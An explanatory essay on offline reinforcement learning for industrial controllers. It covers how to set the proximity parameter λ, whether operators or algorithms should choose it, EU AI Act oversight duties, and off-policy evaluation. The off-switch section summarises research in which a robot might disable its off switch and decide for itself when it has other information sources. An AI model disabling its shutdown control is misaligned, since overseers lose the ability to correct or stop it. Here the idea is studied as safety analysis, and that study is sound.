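# User control over offline learned policies: why it matters and when it can replace automated tuning

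## Offline learned policies and the setting that keeps them close to past behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning methods train an automatic controller from records of how a system ran in the past. The controller doesn't experiment on the system during training, which makes the approach attractive for turbines, chemical plants and other machinery where experiments are expensive or could do damage. Training produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on the system's current condition.

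Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on the operating records of a commercial data centre and let it run the air-cooling units there for a total of 2,000 hours. The policy cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21 percent and broke no safety limit. But the records came from conventional controllers and covered only a narrow range of actions. Operating records are usually limited in this way, which creates the central difficulty of this subject. Nearly every offline method has a number that sets how far the new policy may depart from past behaviour, and the records alone are seldom enough to identify the best value.

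### A controller and its records

A gas turbine can serve as the example throughout. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) describes a simplified version, a simulator called the industrial benchmark. It doesn't model any particular machine, but its designers, most of them at Siemens, included the difficulties they had met with gas and wind turbines.

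The *state* is the condition of the machine at one moment. The controller sees part of it: the load that customers demand, the positions of three control settings (velocity, gain and shift), and current readings of consumption and fatigue, which *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains as energy use and mechanical wear. An *action* is a change to the three control settings. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here

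reward = −consumption − 3 × fatigue,

so that one unit of wear costs as much as three units of energy. The two costs pull against each other, since changes to velocity and gain that save energy add wear. Some effects also arrive late. Operating cost shows up in the readings only five to nine steps after the action that caused it.

Because of such delays, judging an action by the next reward makes little sense. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counted for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) uses γ = 0.97, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about a twentieth as much as an immediate one.

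The *behaviour policy* is whatever controlled the turbine while the data was recorded, such as an operator, a team on shifts or an older controller. In process plants it is often unknown, and *HOFLON* (2025) notes that it may be any mixture of manual operation and supervisory control. The simplest way to use its records is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy only to imitate. Training reduces the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded action in each recorded state. Cloning needs no reward, but at best it runs the turbine as well as before.

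### Why optimisation drifts towards overrated actions

To outperform the operators, a policy has to act differently from them. Training therefore requires estimating what would happen if the operators had acted differently, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call "what if" questions in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. These estimates come from a model fitted to data from the operators' own actions.

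Many methods fit a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Each line of the records supplies a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take next. The trouble sits in that last term. If no operator ever took an action like π(s′) in a state like s′, the value of Q there is a guess, and training copies the guess back into the value of the earlier action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error*.

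Guesses can be too low as well as too high, but the errors don't cancel because training looks for the action with the highest estimate. Suppose twenty untried actions all have a true value of 10, and the estimates scatter around 10 with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 3. The highest of the twenty estimates will on average be about 15.6, so a policy that picks that action will on average do about 5.6 worse than estimated. A learner with access to the machine would try the action and lower its estimate after the disappointing result, but a learner limited to fixed records can't make that correction.

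Fujimoto and colleagues showed the damage on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two copies of a standard algorithm, DDPG, trained at the same time on the same data, but only one controlled the robot and generated that data. The other did much worse in every trial. Both had the same algorithm and data, so lack of data or a bad learning rule can hardly explain the gap. In another test, the data came from a trained expert. The offline learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

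Methods without a value function have the same weakness. Some fit a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and then improve the policy in imagined runs through that model. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warned that optimisation can steer such a policy into regions where the model overestimates returns, so that it does well in imagined runs but poorly in real ones. They also ran DDPG on industrial benchmark data from a mediocre controller that never explored. Its 10th-percentile return was about −960, compared with −83 for their own method, which keeps the policy near the data. Their method also uses a dynamics model, which DDPG does not, so the gap can't be attributed to closeness alone. But three methods that stay near the data and use value functions scored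 between −103 and −114, which suggests that closeness explains most of the gap.

### A penalty on distance

The common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from past behaviour. In its simplest form, training looks for the policy with the highest score, where

score = λ × estimated return − (1 − λ) × distance.

The number λ is the *proximity setting*. At λ = 0 only distance counts, so the best policy imitates past behaviour, while at λ = 1 only the estimated return counts. In their 2022 version, Swazinna and colleagues calculate distance by taking the squared difference between the policy's action and a cloned behaviour policy's action at each step, then summing these over a simulated run. Their 2020 method measured how unusual each state-action pair was compared with the recorded pairs.

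The penalty helps because estimates are better where there are data. Levine and colleagues point out that limiting how much the policy differs from the behaviour policy also limits how much the states it visits can differ from the recorded ones. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in systems with finitely many states and no randomness, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. The theorem doesn't cover a real turbine, which is noisy and has continuous controls.

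Now suppose there are three candidate policies for the turbine. A imitates the operators exactly. B makes modest changes at high load. C takes the machine into a regime that the operators never used. Their estimated returns are 10, 13 and 18, and their distances 0, 2 and 9. (Benchmark returns are negative, but adding the same constant to all of them leaves the ranking as it was.)

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
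|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −3.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | B |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.6 | C |

A is the best choice for any λ below 0.4, B between 0.4 and about 0.58, and C above that. Actual training adjusts the weights of a neural network instead of picking from a list of three, but it involves the same trade-off.

The same value of λ can have different effects on different machines, partly because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Halving the unit of reward doubles the estimated returns to 20, 26 and 36, and λ = 0.5 then picks C instead of B, although the turbine has not changed. Rescaling the rewards before training, as Swazinna and colleagues do, removes some of this dependence. However, *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) reports that the appropriate weight varies substantially with the task as well as with the scale of the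 reward, and describes searching for a new weight for every task as impractical in real deployments.

Changing λ changes the goal itself, whereas a good step size for an optimiser only helps it reach the same goal faster. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes this point about a related penalty, based on how differently two policies spread their probabilities over actions. If that penalty is strong enough, the problem becomes trivial, because the old policy is already close to optimal for the penalised goal and the data add nothing.

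### Two turbines with the same records

Which of the three policies is best depends on their true returns. Here are two possibilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| True return, first turbine | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| True return, second turbine | 10 | 12 | 3 |

C is the best choice on the first turbine, where the estimates are only slightly optimistic, but disastrous on the second, where wear rises steeply in the regime where C operates. If the operators never ran either turbine in that regime, both would have produced the same records, and no procedure that uses only the records could tell them apart. The industrial benchmark contains a mechanism like the second turbine's, since fatigue there follows a different formula once a hidden variable reaches its limit.

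Wrongly choosing λ = 0.8 does more harm than wrongly choosing λ = 0.5. *Regret* is the performance lost relative to a stated comparison. With λ = 0.8, regret against the best candidate is 0 on the first turbine and 9 on the second, where the new policy also performs 7 worse than the operators it replaced. With λ = 0.5, the regrets are 5 and 0. An engineer who cared only about the average would choose C if the chance of having the second turbine were below 5 in 14, or about 36 percent. The records don't contain that probability, but it might come from the manufacturer's drawings or from experience with a sister machine. An engineer who minds a loss more than a missed gain would want the probability to be well below 36 percent before choosing C.

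The example is deliberately extreme. With more varied records, two turbines this different would be less likely to both fit the data. In the 2020 experiments by Swazinna and colleagues, a policy learned from a deliberately bad controller's data had a 10th-percentile return of −322 when the controller never deviated from its rule, −126 when 20 percent of its actions were random, and −73 when 80 percent were. But few plant managers would let a turbine take random actions to get better records.

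### Why held-out data do not settle the choice

In most of machine learning, choosing a setting like this is routine. To pick one for an image classifier, someone sets aside some labelled pictures, trains on the rest with several settings, and keeps the setting that produces the fewest mistakes on the pictures set aside. This works because those pictures resemble the ones the classifier will be used on, and because each is labelled with the correct answer.

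Parts of an offline method can be checked the same way. A dynamics model's predictions can be compared with the next states in the records. Swazinna and colleagues held back a tenth of their data and kept the models that predicted it best. Imitation can be tested similarly against held-out actions. Neither test shows much about performance in conditions far from the data. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case result for imitation in which the number of mistakes over a run of H steps can grow with H² times the error rate, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and more mistakes. At an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that term is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

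There is no such test for λ. Held-out records show what the operators did and what followed, so comparing policy C with them shows only that it acts differently, as intended. Scoring C requires an estimate of its return, and the estimate of 18 is what is in doubt. Choosing λ for the highest estimated return leads to λ = 1, because free optimisation makes that estimate as large as it can, while choosing it for the closest imitation leads to λ = 0. Swazinna and colleagues describe the obstacle as knowing when the evaluation method itself can no longer be trusted.

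A separate estimator can help, and a whole field, off-policy evaluation, is devoted to estimating one policy's performance from another policy's records. But these estimators have settings too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that tuning a learned policy with a standard evaluator leaves the evaluator's own settings untuned, even when the data cover the relevant actions well.

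*Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) studies the choice among several model classes for one-step decisions. As in supervised learning, a class may be too simple to fit the truth or too rich for the amount of data. Offline learning adds a third source of error, poor coverage of the actions that matter. The paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee the best balance of all three, whereas hold-out methods in supervised learning come close to the best balance of the first two. This doesn't rule out choosing λ from records, because the theorem concerns model classes and the paper also found algorithms that succeed when any one of the three errors is ignored. But it does show that cleverer use of the same data won't provide a general substitute for the held-out test.

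Published results tend to obscure the problem. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that many papers report scores after extensive tuning in the same environment the method is supposed never to use. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bus control, acknowledges that it first chose its settings by simulating the resulting policies in the "real environment", and calls this common practice. On a working turbine, unlike in a simulator, each trial of a bad setting wastes fuel and wears the machine.

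### Who should choose

Swazinna and colleagues responded in 2022 by training a single policy that accepts any λ while it runs, letting the *user* choose the value. The user is the operator, engineer or other person responsible for the system. An *adjustable policy* is one whose proximity setting can change without retraining. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023) added an autopilot in *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*. They still held that nobody can determine the right amount of regularisation with certainty, but expert time is expensive and one person may have many machines to watch. Their autopilot is a case of *automated tuning*, in which an algorithm picks the setting, whether from records alone or from trials on the running system.

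The remaining questions are why a user should control this setting at all and when the user's choice can replace automated tuning. A person who has only the records can't tell the two turbines apart any better than an algorithm can. Any advantage the user has must come from knowledge of the machine, from preferences that the reward omits, or from watching the turbine as λ changes. An algorithm connected to the same sensors can also do much of that watching.

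## Arguments for leaving the setting to the user, and the objections

Swazinna and colleagues (2022) gave several reasons for user control without separating them. Swazinna's doctoral thesis, *Policy Regularization for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), develops them with the example of a wind-turbine operator. Some of these reasons support letting a person choose λ, but others support only keeping λ adjustable after training, which would also let an algorithm choose it.

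### The setting is hard to tune offline

The records seldom show which λ is best. A low value isn't a safe default, because the policy may hardly improve on the old controller, and Swazinna expects the project would then end for lack of gains. A separate evaluator may not help much. Swazinna and colleagues argue that anyone who finds a more accurate way to judge policies should use it for training, and the new policy would then need judging too.

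That argument is slightly overstated. When training picks the highest of twenty estimates, a new estimate of the winner can reveal that the original was too high, provided its errors are independent of the earlier ones. But two estimators fitted to the same records must both extrapolate to regions those records don't cover, so their errors are least likely to be independent where independence matters most.

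Even if offline tuning is as unreliable as Swazinna and colleagues believe, this only shows that λ should be chosen once the policy is running. A user who raises λ on a live turbine is testing settings, and an algorithm with the same permission could do that too. The 2022 paper recommends starting at λ = 0, raising it in small steps, and returning to the last good value once performance stops rising or "the user is otherwise not satisfied". A year later, they turned the performance condition into a rule that a program can follow. The program doesn't account for the user's other reasons for being dissatisfied, so the case for leaving λ to a person depends on how much those reasons matter.

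### Familiar behaviour earns trust

An adjustable policy should act like the controller the operators already know when λ = 0. Swazinna and colleagues want users to start there, to check that the policy can reproduce the old behaviour and to gain confidence in it. They also made the policy deterministic, because they expect practitioners to distrust a controller that acts partly at random.

The check at λ = 0 is useful whether or not it builds trust. If the policy can't imitate the old controller, something is wrong with the training or the installation, and the operator finds out before trying higher settings. But the operator learns little about those settings from a successful check. In the earlier example with three candidate policies, λ = 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 all select the modest policy B. An operator could grow more confident as B runs well at each of these settings, then get C at λ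 = 0.60, which takes the turbine into a regime nobody has used. A network trained on the whole range of λ will usually change more gradually, but a small increase in λ can still change its behaviour sharply. Wear may also show up only after the operator has judged the policy to be good.

Familiarity is also a poor guide when the old controller was bad. The thesis compares two methods on industrial benchmark records. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to its objective, while MOPO penalises uncertain model predictions and so doesn't tie the policy directly to past actions. With records from a bad controller that never explored, the 10th-percentile return was −326 for TD3+BC and −124 for MOPO. With records from a mediocre controller, TD3+BC did better, at about −80 compared with −102 for MOPO. The methods differ in other ways too, but this is the pattern one would expect if staying close to past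 behaviour helps only when that behaviour is worth imitating.

Swazinna and colleagues ran their experiments in simulators, where they could measure return but not whether operators trust an adjustable policy more.

### Preferences that the reward leaves out

The wind-turbine operator in Swazinna's thesis gradually gives the policy more freedom, and takes it back on seeing vibrations or risky rotational speeds, even if the reward accounts for neither. Swazinna adds that behaviour may bother a user without lowering the return, because it is unfamiliar or because the user sees that the machine is heading towards a dangerous state.

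This is the best argument for letting a person choose λ, because better search would not remove the advantage. An algorithm that tunes λ for return will keep a setting that shakes the tower if the reward doesn't penalize shaking.

An alternative to user control is to correct the reward. If the turbine has a vibration sensor, engineers can subtract some multiple of its reading from the reward and retrain the policy. For a concern that is known, measurable and stable, that's better than asking an operator to watch for it indefinitely. However, somebody has to think of vibration before training, and old records may not include it. Somebody also has to choose its weight. The industrial benchmark weights wear three times as heavily as energy, and another owner might reasonably want five times. With an adjustable policy, the user doesn't have to specify any weights and only needs to recognise an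 acceptable result.

A single number gives the user only limited control. Raising λ introduces departures from past behaviour in an order that depends on their estimated gain and their distance from that behaviour, and the user may object to an earlier departure but not a later one. Suppose training has found two possible changes to how the turbine runs, each independent of the other.

| | Estimated gain | Distance | Cost of vibration to the user | Policy adopts it when |
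|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change at low load | 3 | 4 | 0 | λ > 0.57 |
| Change at high load | 2 | 1 | 4 | λ > 0.33 |

The high-load change raises the penalised score once 2λ exceeds 1 − λ, at about λ = 0.33, and the low-load change does so once 3λ exceeds 4(1 − λ), at about λ = 0.57. If the estimated gains are correct, a λ between these thresholds is worth 2 − 4 = −2 to the user, and anything higher is worth 5 − 4 = 1. The low-load change alone would be worth 3, but no fixed λ produces that change by itself. The step-by-step procedure makes matters worse, because a user who reaches λ = 0.35, dislikes the vibration and returns to zero will never find out that 0.6 would have been an improvement.

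A user can gain more by adjusting λ with the load. The formula in the 2022 paper lets the user's choice of λ depend on the current state, so the operator could set it to 0.6 at low load and 0 at high load, and gain the full 3. But then someone has to adjust λ whenever the load rises or falls. If both changes applied under the same conditions, no schedule of λ would separate them.

### Experts as users of a tool

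Swazinna and colleagues complain that most algorithms seem intended to make human practitioners obsolete. They would rather offer something practitioners want to use. The thesis argues that an AI system is obliged to give the user utility and control. It adds two practical reasons, which are that operators can keep a learned policy out of the plant and that an expert working with an AI system will probably choose better than either would alone.

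The gatekeeper point is about adoption, so it could justify a control that did nothing for performance if it got a good policy accepted. The claim about better choices is a prediction that should be tested by studying people who use such controls. Swazinna supports this claim with medical diagnosis. Classifiers have beaten experts on benchmarks for skin cancer, yet few patients want a fully automated diagnosis, so researchers have built tools that show doctors the images and diagnoses of similar past patients. The comparison is not very close, because the retrieved images give the doctor new evidence about the case, whereas λ gives the operator a new option without evidence about whether to take it.

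Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who works on human-computer interaction, argued in 2020 that a design can have high levels of both automation and human control, so handing a task to the machine need not reduce the person's control. Swazinna and colleagues place their method in that tradition. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can override the settings. Similarly, the learned policy would adjust velocity, gain and shift at every step, while the operator would decide how far it might depart from past practice.

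Automation and user control can therefore go together, but an adjustable setting doesn't guarantee control. The photographer sees the result at once and a bad picture does no harm, whereas some of the harm from a bad turbine setting shows up late. An operator who can neither predict what a higher λ will do nor test it quickly and safely has only formal control.

### Approving actions, choosing among them, or setting the policy's character

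How much control people have also depends on what they are deciding. Supervision is closest when an operator approves each action before it takes effect. The operator can then reject one change and let the rest through, but a run of 100 steps requires 100 decisions, each about an action whose consequences come later. Anyone who approves routine proposals all day may also stop examining them.

A looser arrangement lets the user choose from a short list of actions. Swazinna and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2020), who designed *set-valued policies* for clinicians. An ordinary policy returns one action for each state, while a set-valued policy returns every action whose estimated value is close to the best. Suppose three treatments have estimated values of 100, 97 and 80, and the tolerance is 5 percent. The clinician sees the first two and chooses between them, perhaps by considering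 a side effect or a patient's wishes that the model doesn't include.

If the estimates are right, the tolerance limits how much value the clinician's choice can give up, but small losses add up. If each of ten successive choices gives up 5 percent of the value still attainable, only about 60 percent remains at the end (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A useful guarantee therefore has to allow for later choices as well as the present one. Extrapolation error is also a problem, since two treatments may look equally good only because the records contain little about one of them.

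With λ, the user adjusts the behavior of the whole policy. One decision can stand for months and takes far less attention than approving individual actions, but the user can't refuse one action and keep the others. λ also doesn't limit the loss the way a menu of near-equal actions is meant to, unless someone caps its range. The speed of the system often determines whether it is practical to control individual actions or only the whole policy. A clinician may have hours between treatment decisions and can consider a menu each time, but the operator of a turbine controller that acts every few seconds can do little more than adjust the overall policy.

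Even general terms take time to set. An operator who tries λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with a single run at each value, needs 21 runs. Twenty turbines would need 420, and noisy returns would require repeats. Because this demands so much of experts, Swazinna and colleagues added their autopilot in 2023, with users taking over in critical situations or whenever they wish. This is a sensible concession, but it changes the user's job. A user who rarely adjusts λ has to notice that a situation is critical and then remember enough about λ to set it well.

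### What a user's judgement is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model from AI safety research that helps to work out when it is worth asking a person. In the model, a robot is considering an action with utility U for a human. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is uncertain what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

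The same structure fits a proposal to raise λ. Let U be the total gain or loss from the change by the user's own standards, including any effect on vibration, and let keeping the present setting be worth 0. An algorithm that decides alone picks the better option on average, which is worth max(E[U], 0), where E denotes the expected value. A perfect judge allows the change when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so deferring to that judge is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is strictly greater whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. They compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

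Suppose a change is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6. Its average value is −1, so an algorithm acting alone should keep the current setting, which gives 0. A perfect judge would approve the change only when it is good, for an average of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

Now suppose the user makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the change is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

½ × (1 − e) × 4 − ½ × e × 6 = 2 − 5e.

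Leaving the setting to the user is worth 1 unit at an error rate of 20 percent and nothing at 40 percent. If we also subtract half a unit for the time the user spends on each decision, the benefit reaches zero at 30 percent.

The tolerable error rate depends heavily on how much information the algorithm already has. In the next table, the stakes stay at +4 and −6 while the probability that the change is good varies.

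| Probability that the change is good | Algorithm alone | Perfect user | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

At 0.6 the average gain from the change is zero, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing and any user who does better than a coin toss helps. At 0.99 only an exceptionally reliable user would improve on the algorithm. The case for asking a user therefore weakens as the evidence about a setting gets better, even if the user is as competent as before.

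The kind of error matters too. When a proposed change is equally likely to be good or bad, a cautious user who blocks half of the good changes and lets through a tenth of the bad ones is worth 0.7. A bold user who blocks a tenth of the good changes and lets through half of the bad ones is worth 0.3. A user who approves everything is worth −1, which is worse than having no proposal.

The humans in the 2016 paper make fewer errors when more is at stake, rather than erring at a flat rate. They approve an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. In the example with even odds, deferring to such a user stops being worthwhile when β is about 12.8. At that point, the user blocks the good change about 42 percent of the time and allows the bad one about 38 percent of the time, so the flat 40 percent error rate is a fair approximation.

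For a normally distributed U with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of deferring over the best unaided choice:

advantage = σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r is the average rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, and c is the probability that the user overrules the robot's best guess. If approvals don't depend on U, r is zero, and asking the user can't help and usually does harm. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with safety, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

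### Assumptions of the model and later replies

The basic game assumes that the human knows U, but a turbine operator may be no better than the algorithm at predicting wear in a regime that nobody has tried. Such an operator could reliably recognise an unpleasant vibration and still be close to guessing about fatigue. The game also assumes that the robot aims at the human's utility, whereas a program that maximises a fixed reward has no incentive to consult anyone. However, the engineer who designs the plant can do the calculation for the program and decide in advance which changes need approval.

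The game contains a single decision, and the human's response is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the second restriction an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A tuning algorithm on a live turbine has another source, since it can try a higher λ for one run and measure the return. But it can't measure what the sensors and the reward leave out, so the user's veto remains valuable mainly for those things.

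Exaggerating the algorithm's uncertainty doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The robot deferred more readily but produced less value for its customers, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

Later papers modelled the human differently. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents irrationality as a random utility function, so that both the human and the agent can be analysed as players. Whether the agent should defer depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's. An agent may reason better and process data faster than the human but know less about what the human wants. A plant might well pair such a tuning program with an experienced operator.

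*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the robot's move as a signal and covers payoffs with several components. Such payoffs suit an operator who cares about both energy and vibration but can't say how much of one to trade for the other. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone. The paper assumes that both sides know the prior probabilities, which it describes as unlikely in practice, and leaves repeated interaction for future work. Interaction is normally repeated when a user sets λ, since they may adjust it many times and learn from each attempt.

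### Blame without influence

A dial can also shift responsibility to someone with little power over the outcome. Suppose a supplier recommends λ = 0.6, the operator enters it, and a bearing fails three months later. The log records the value as the operator's choice. But perhaps nothing on the screen distinguished 0.6 from 0.5, the wear built up unseen, and the manager was expecting the savings. The operator would then have approved the setting whether or not it was safe. In the off-switch model, such an approval has no value as a safeguard, yet it lets the supplier and the manager blame the operator.

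This objection applies more to how a company uses the control than to the control itself. Operators have real influence if they see evidence of how the settings differ and can lower λ without having to defend the lost savings. The supplier can remain responsible for every value the dial allows. Without these conditions, automated tuning may be fairer, because it leaves responsibility with the people who designed and approved the system.

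### What European law requires

In 2022 Swazinna and colleagues suggested that the law might one day mandate more human control, citing European ethics guidelines from 2019 that made human autonomy and oversight a key requirement. The EU's AI Act has since made oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them in or specify them for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. For certain biometric identification systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

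As of December 2026, this duty doesn't yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

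A legal commentary on Mondaq lists the areas in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure is the area most likely to involve a turbine. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, this area covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and in critical digital infrastructure. The page's example is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

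A policy that only saves energy may not be a safety component. The 2026 regulation excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A turbine policy that trades fuel against wear would therefore probably fall outside the infrastructure category if an independent protection system can always shut the machine down, but probably inside it if the policy could drive the turbine to a dangerous speed with nothing to stop it. The regulation also removes machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 and requires the Commission to add corresponding rules to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

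An adjustable setting would meet only part of the requirement for a system that Article 14 does cover. The Article lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Ability that Article 14 requires | What an adjustable λ contributes |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | A familiar reference point at λ = 0, but no monitoring |
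| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Nothing |
| Interpret its output correctly | Very little, since λ doesn't explain any action |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | A partial override, by moving back towards past behaviour |
| Intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | A way to intervene, but no stop |

The last two rows matter most for a machine. At λ = 0, the same neural network still controls the turbine, but it now imitates the old controller. If a sensor breaks, the network bases that imitation on the faulty readings. An operator would still need a stop control and a way to hand the turbine back to a conventional controller.

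This reading is untested, and there is little guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and that the rest are still in development. But the text of Article 14 doesn't require a person to choose the trade-off between closeness and return. A plant could let an algorithm tune λ and still comply, if its operators could monitor the policy, overrule it and stop it safely.

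## Choosing the setting from the recorded data alone

An algorithm can choose λ without running trials on the plant. It trains a policy at each of several settings, uses the records to estimate how each policy would perform, and deploys the one with the highest estimate. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this workflow that ends by running the top k policies on the real system. With k = 1, no further trials can correct a bad pick, so the choice depends entirely on the estimates.

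The estimates only need to rank the best policy first; they don't have to be accurate. On the second turbine in the earlier three-candidate example, policies A, B and C have true returns of 10, 12 and 3. An evaluator that scored them at 30, 32 and 23 would overestimate every return by 20 but still rank B first.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Paine and colleagues scored policies with *fitted Q-evaluation*. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, had devised it to check whether a learned policy keeps within limits, such as a simulated car staying in its lane. To evaluate a policy π:

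1. Start with any value function Q₀.
2. For every recorded step, with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, compute the target r + γ × Q₀(s′, π(s′)).
3. Fit a new function Q₁ that predicts these targets from s and a, by ordinary regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the newest function until the values settle.
5. Average the final function's value for π's actions over the starting states in the records. This average is the score.

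The targets resemble those used in training, but here the policy stays fixed. In the training method that Le and colleagues used, each target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. Evaluation uses the action that π would choose, so it doesn't itself select for overrated actions. π may still choose many of them, because training picked its actions for their high estimates.

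Errors can also build up over the rounds. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 whatever the controller does, and γ = 0.9, so that any policy's true return is 10. Starting from Q₀ = 0, successive rounds give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. Suppose also that π chooses actions that never appear in the records, and that each fit puts their value 0.5 too high. The first error raises the next round's targets by 0.45, each new fit adds another 0.5, and the score eventually settles at 15, which is 5 too high. At γ = 0.97, the value in the industrial benchmark experiments, the error would grow to almost 17.

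Even so, fitted Q-evaluation did surprisingly well, given its simplicity, in a comparison of 33 evaluation methods described in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* estimates the new policy's return without a value function. It averages the returns of the recorded runs, giving more weight to runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the behaviour policy was. For each step of a run, the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action is divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios.

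Suppose the old controller chose between two actions by tossing a coin at each of 10 steps. The new policy always takes the first action, which earns a return of 10. A recorded run matches the new policy with probability 1 in 1,024, so matching runs get a weight of 1,024 and all others get zero. With 1,000 recorded runs, the estimate has a 38 percent chance of being 0 and a 37 percent chance of being 10.24, and is otherwise at least 20.48. The estimate averages exactly 10 across possible sets of records, which is why Le and colleagues call the method unbiased, but the estimate from any single set is nearly useless.

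Longer runs make this much worse. At 20 steps, it would take about a million runs to expect one match. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the method suits only short decision problems. A plant may not be able to use the method at all if its old controller always responded to a given state in the same way, because the records then contain no run in which the controller did what a different policy would do.

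### How well the scores ranked policies

Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of several simulated tasks, including a humanoid that steers by camera images. They used three algorithms that differ in how closely they follow the data. Behaviour cloning only imitates the recorded actions, while CRR also favours those with high estimated values. D4PG optimises the estimated value without keeping the policy near past behaviour, which corresponds to λ = 1. All three update their value functions in the same way, so differences in the quality of the estimates come from the policies. The researchers ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true return.

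The value functions learned in training overestimated returns on every task, most for D4PG and least for cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies looked best by these estimates but performed worst. Rescoring the same policies with fitted Q-evaluation reduced the overestimation considerably, although D4PG's estimates were still the least accurate. Paine and colleagues concluded that careful offline selection can reliably find a policy close to the best in the set, and that policies near the behaviour policy are easier to rank.

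That last finding complicates the choice of λ, because the scores are most reliable at low settings, where the policy can't improve much on the operators, and least reliable at high settings, where a mistake could do serious harm.

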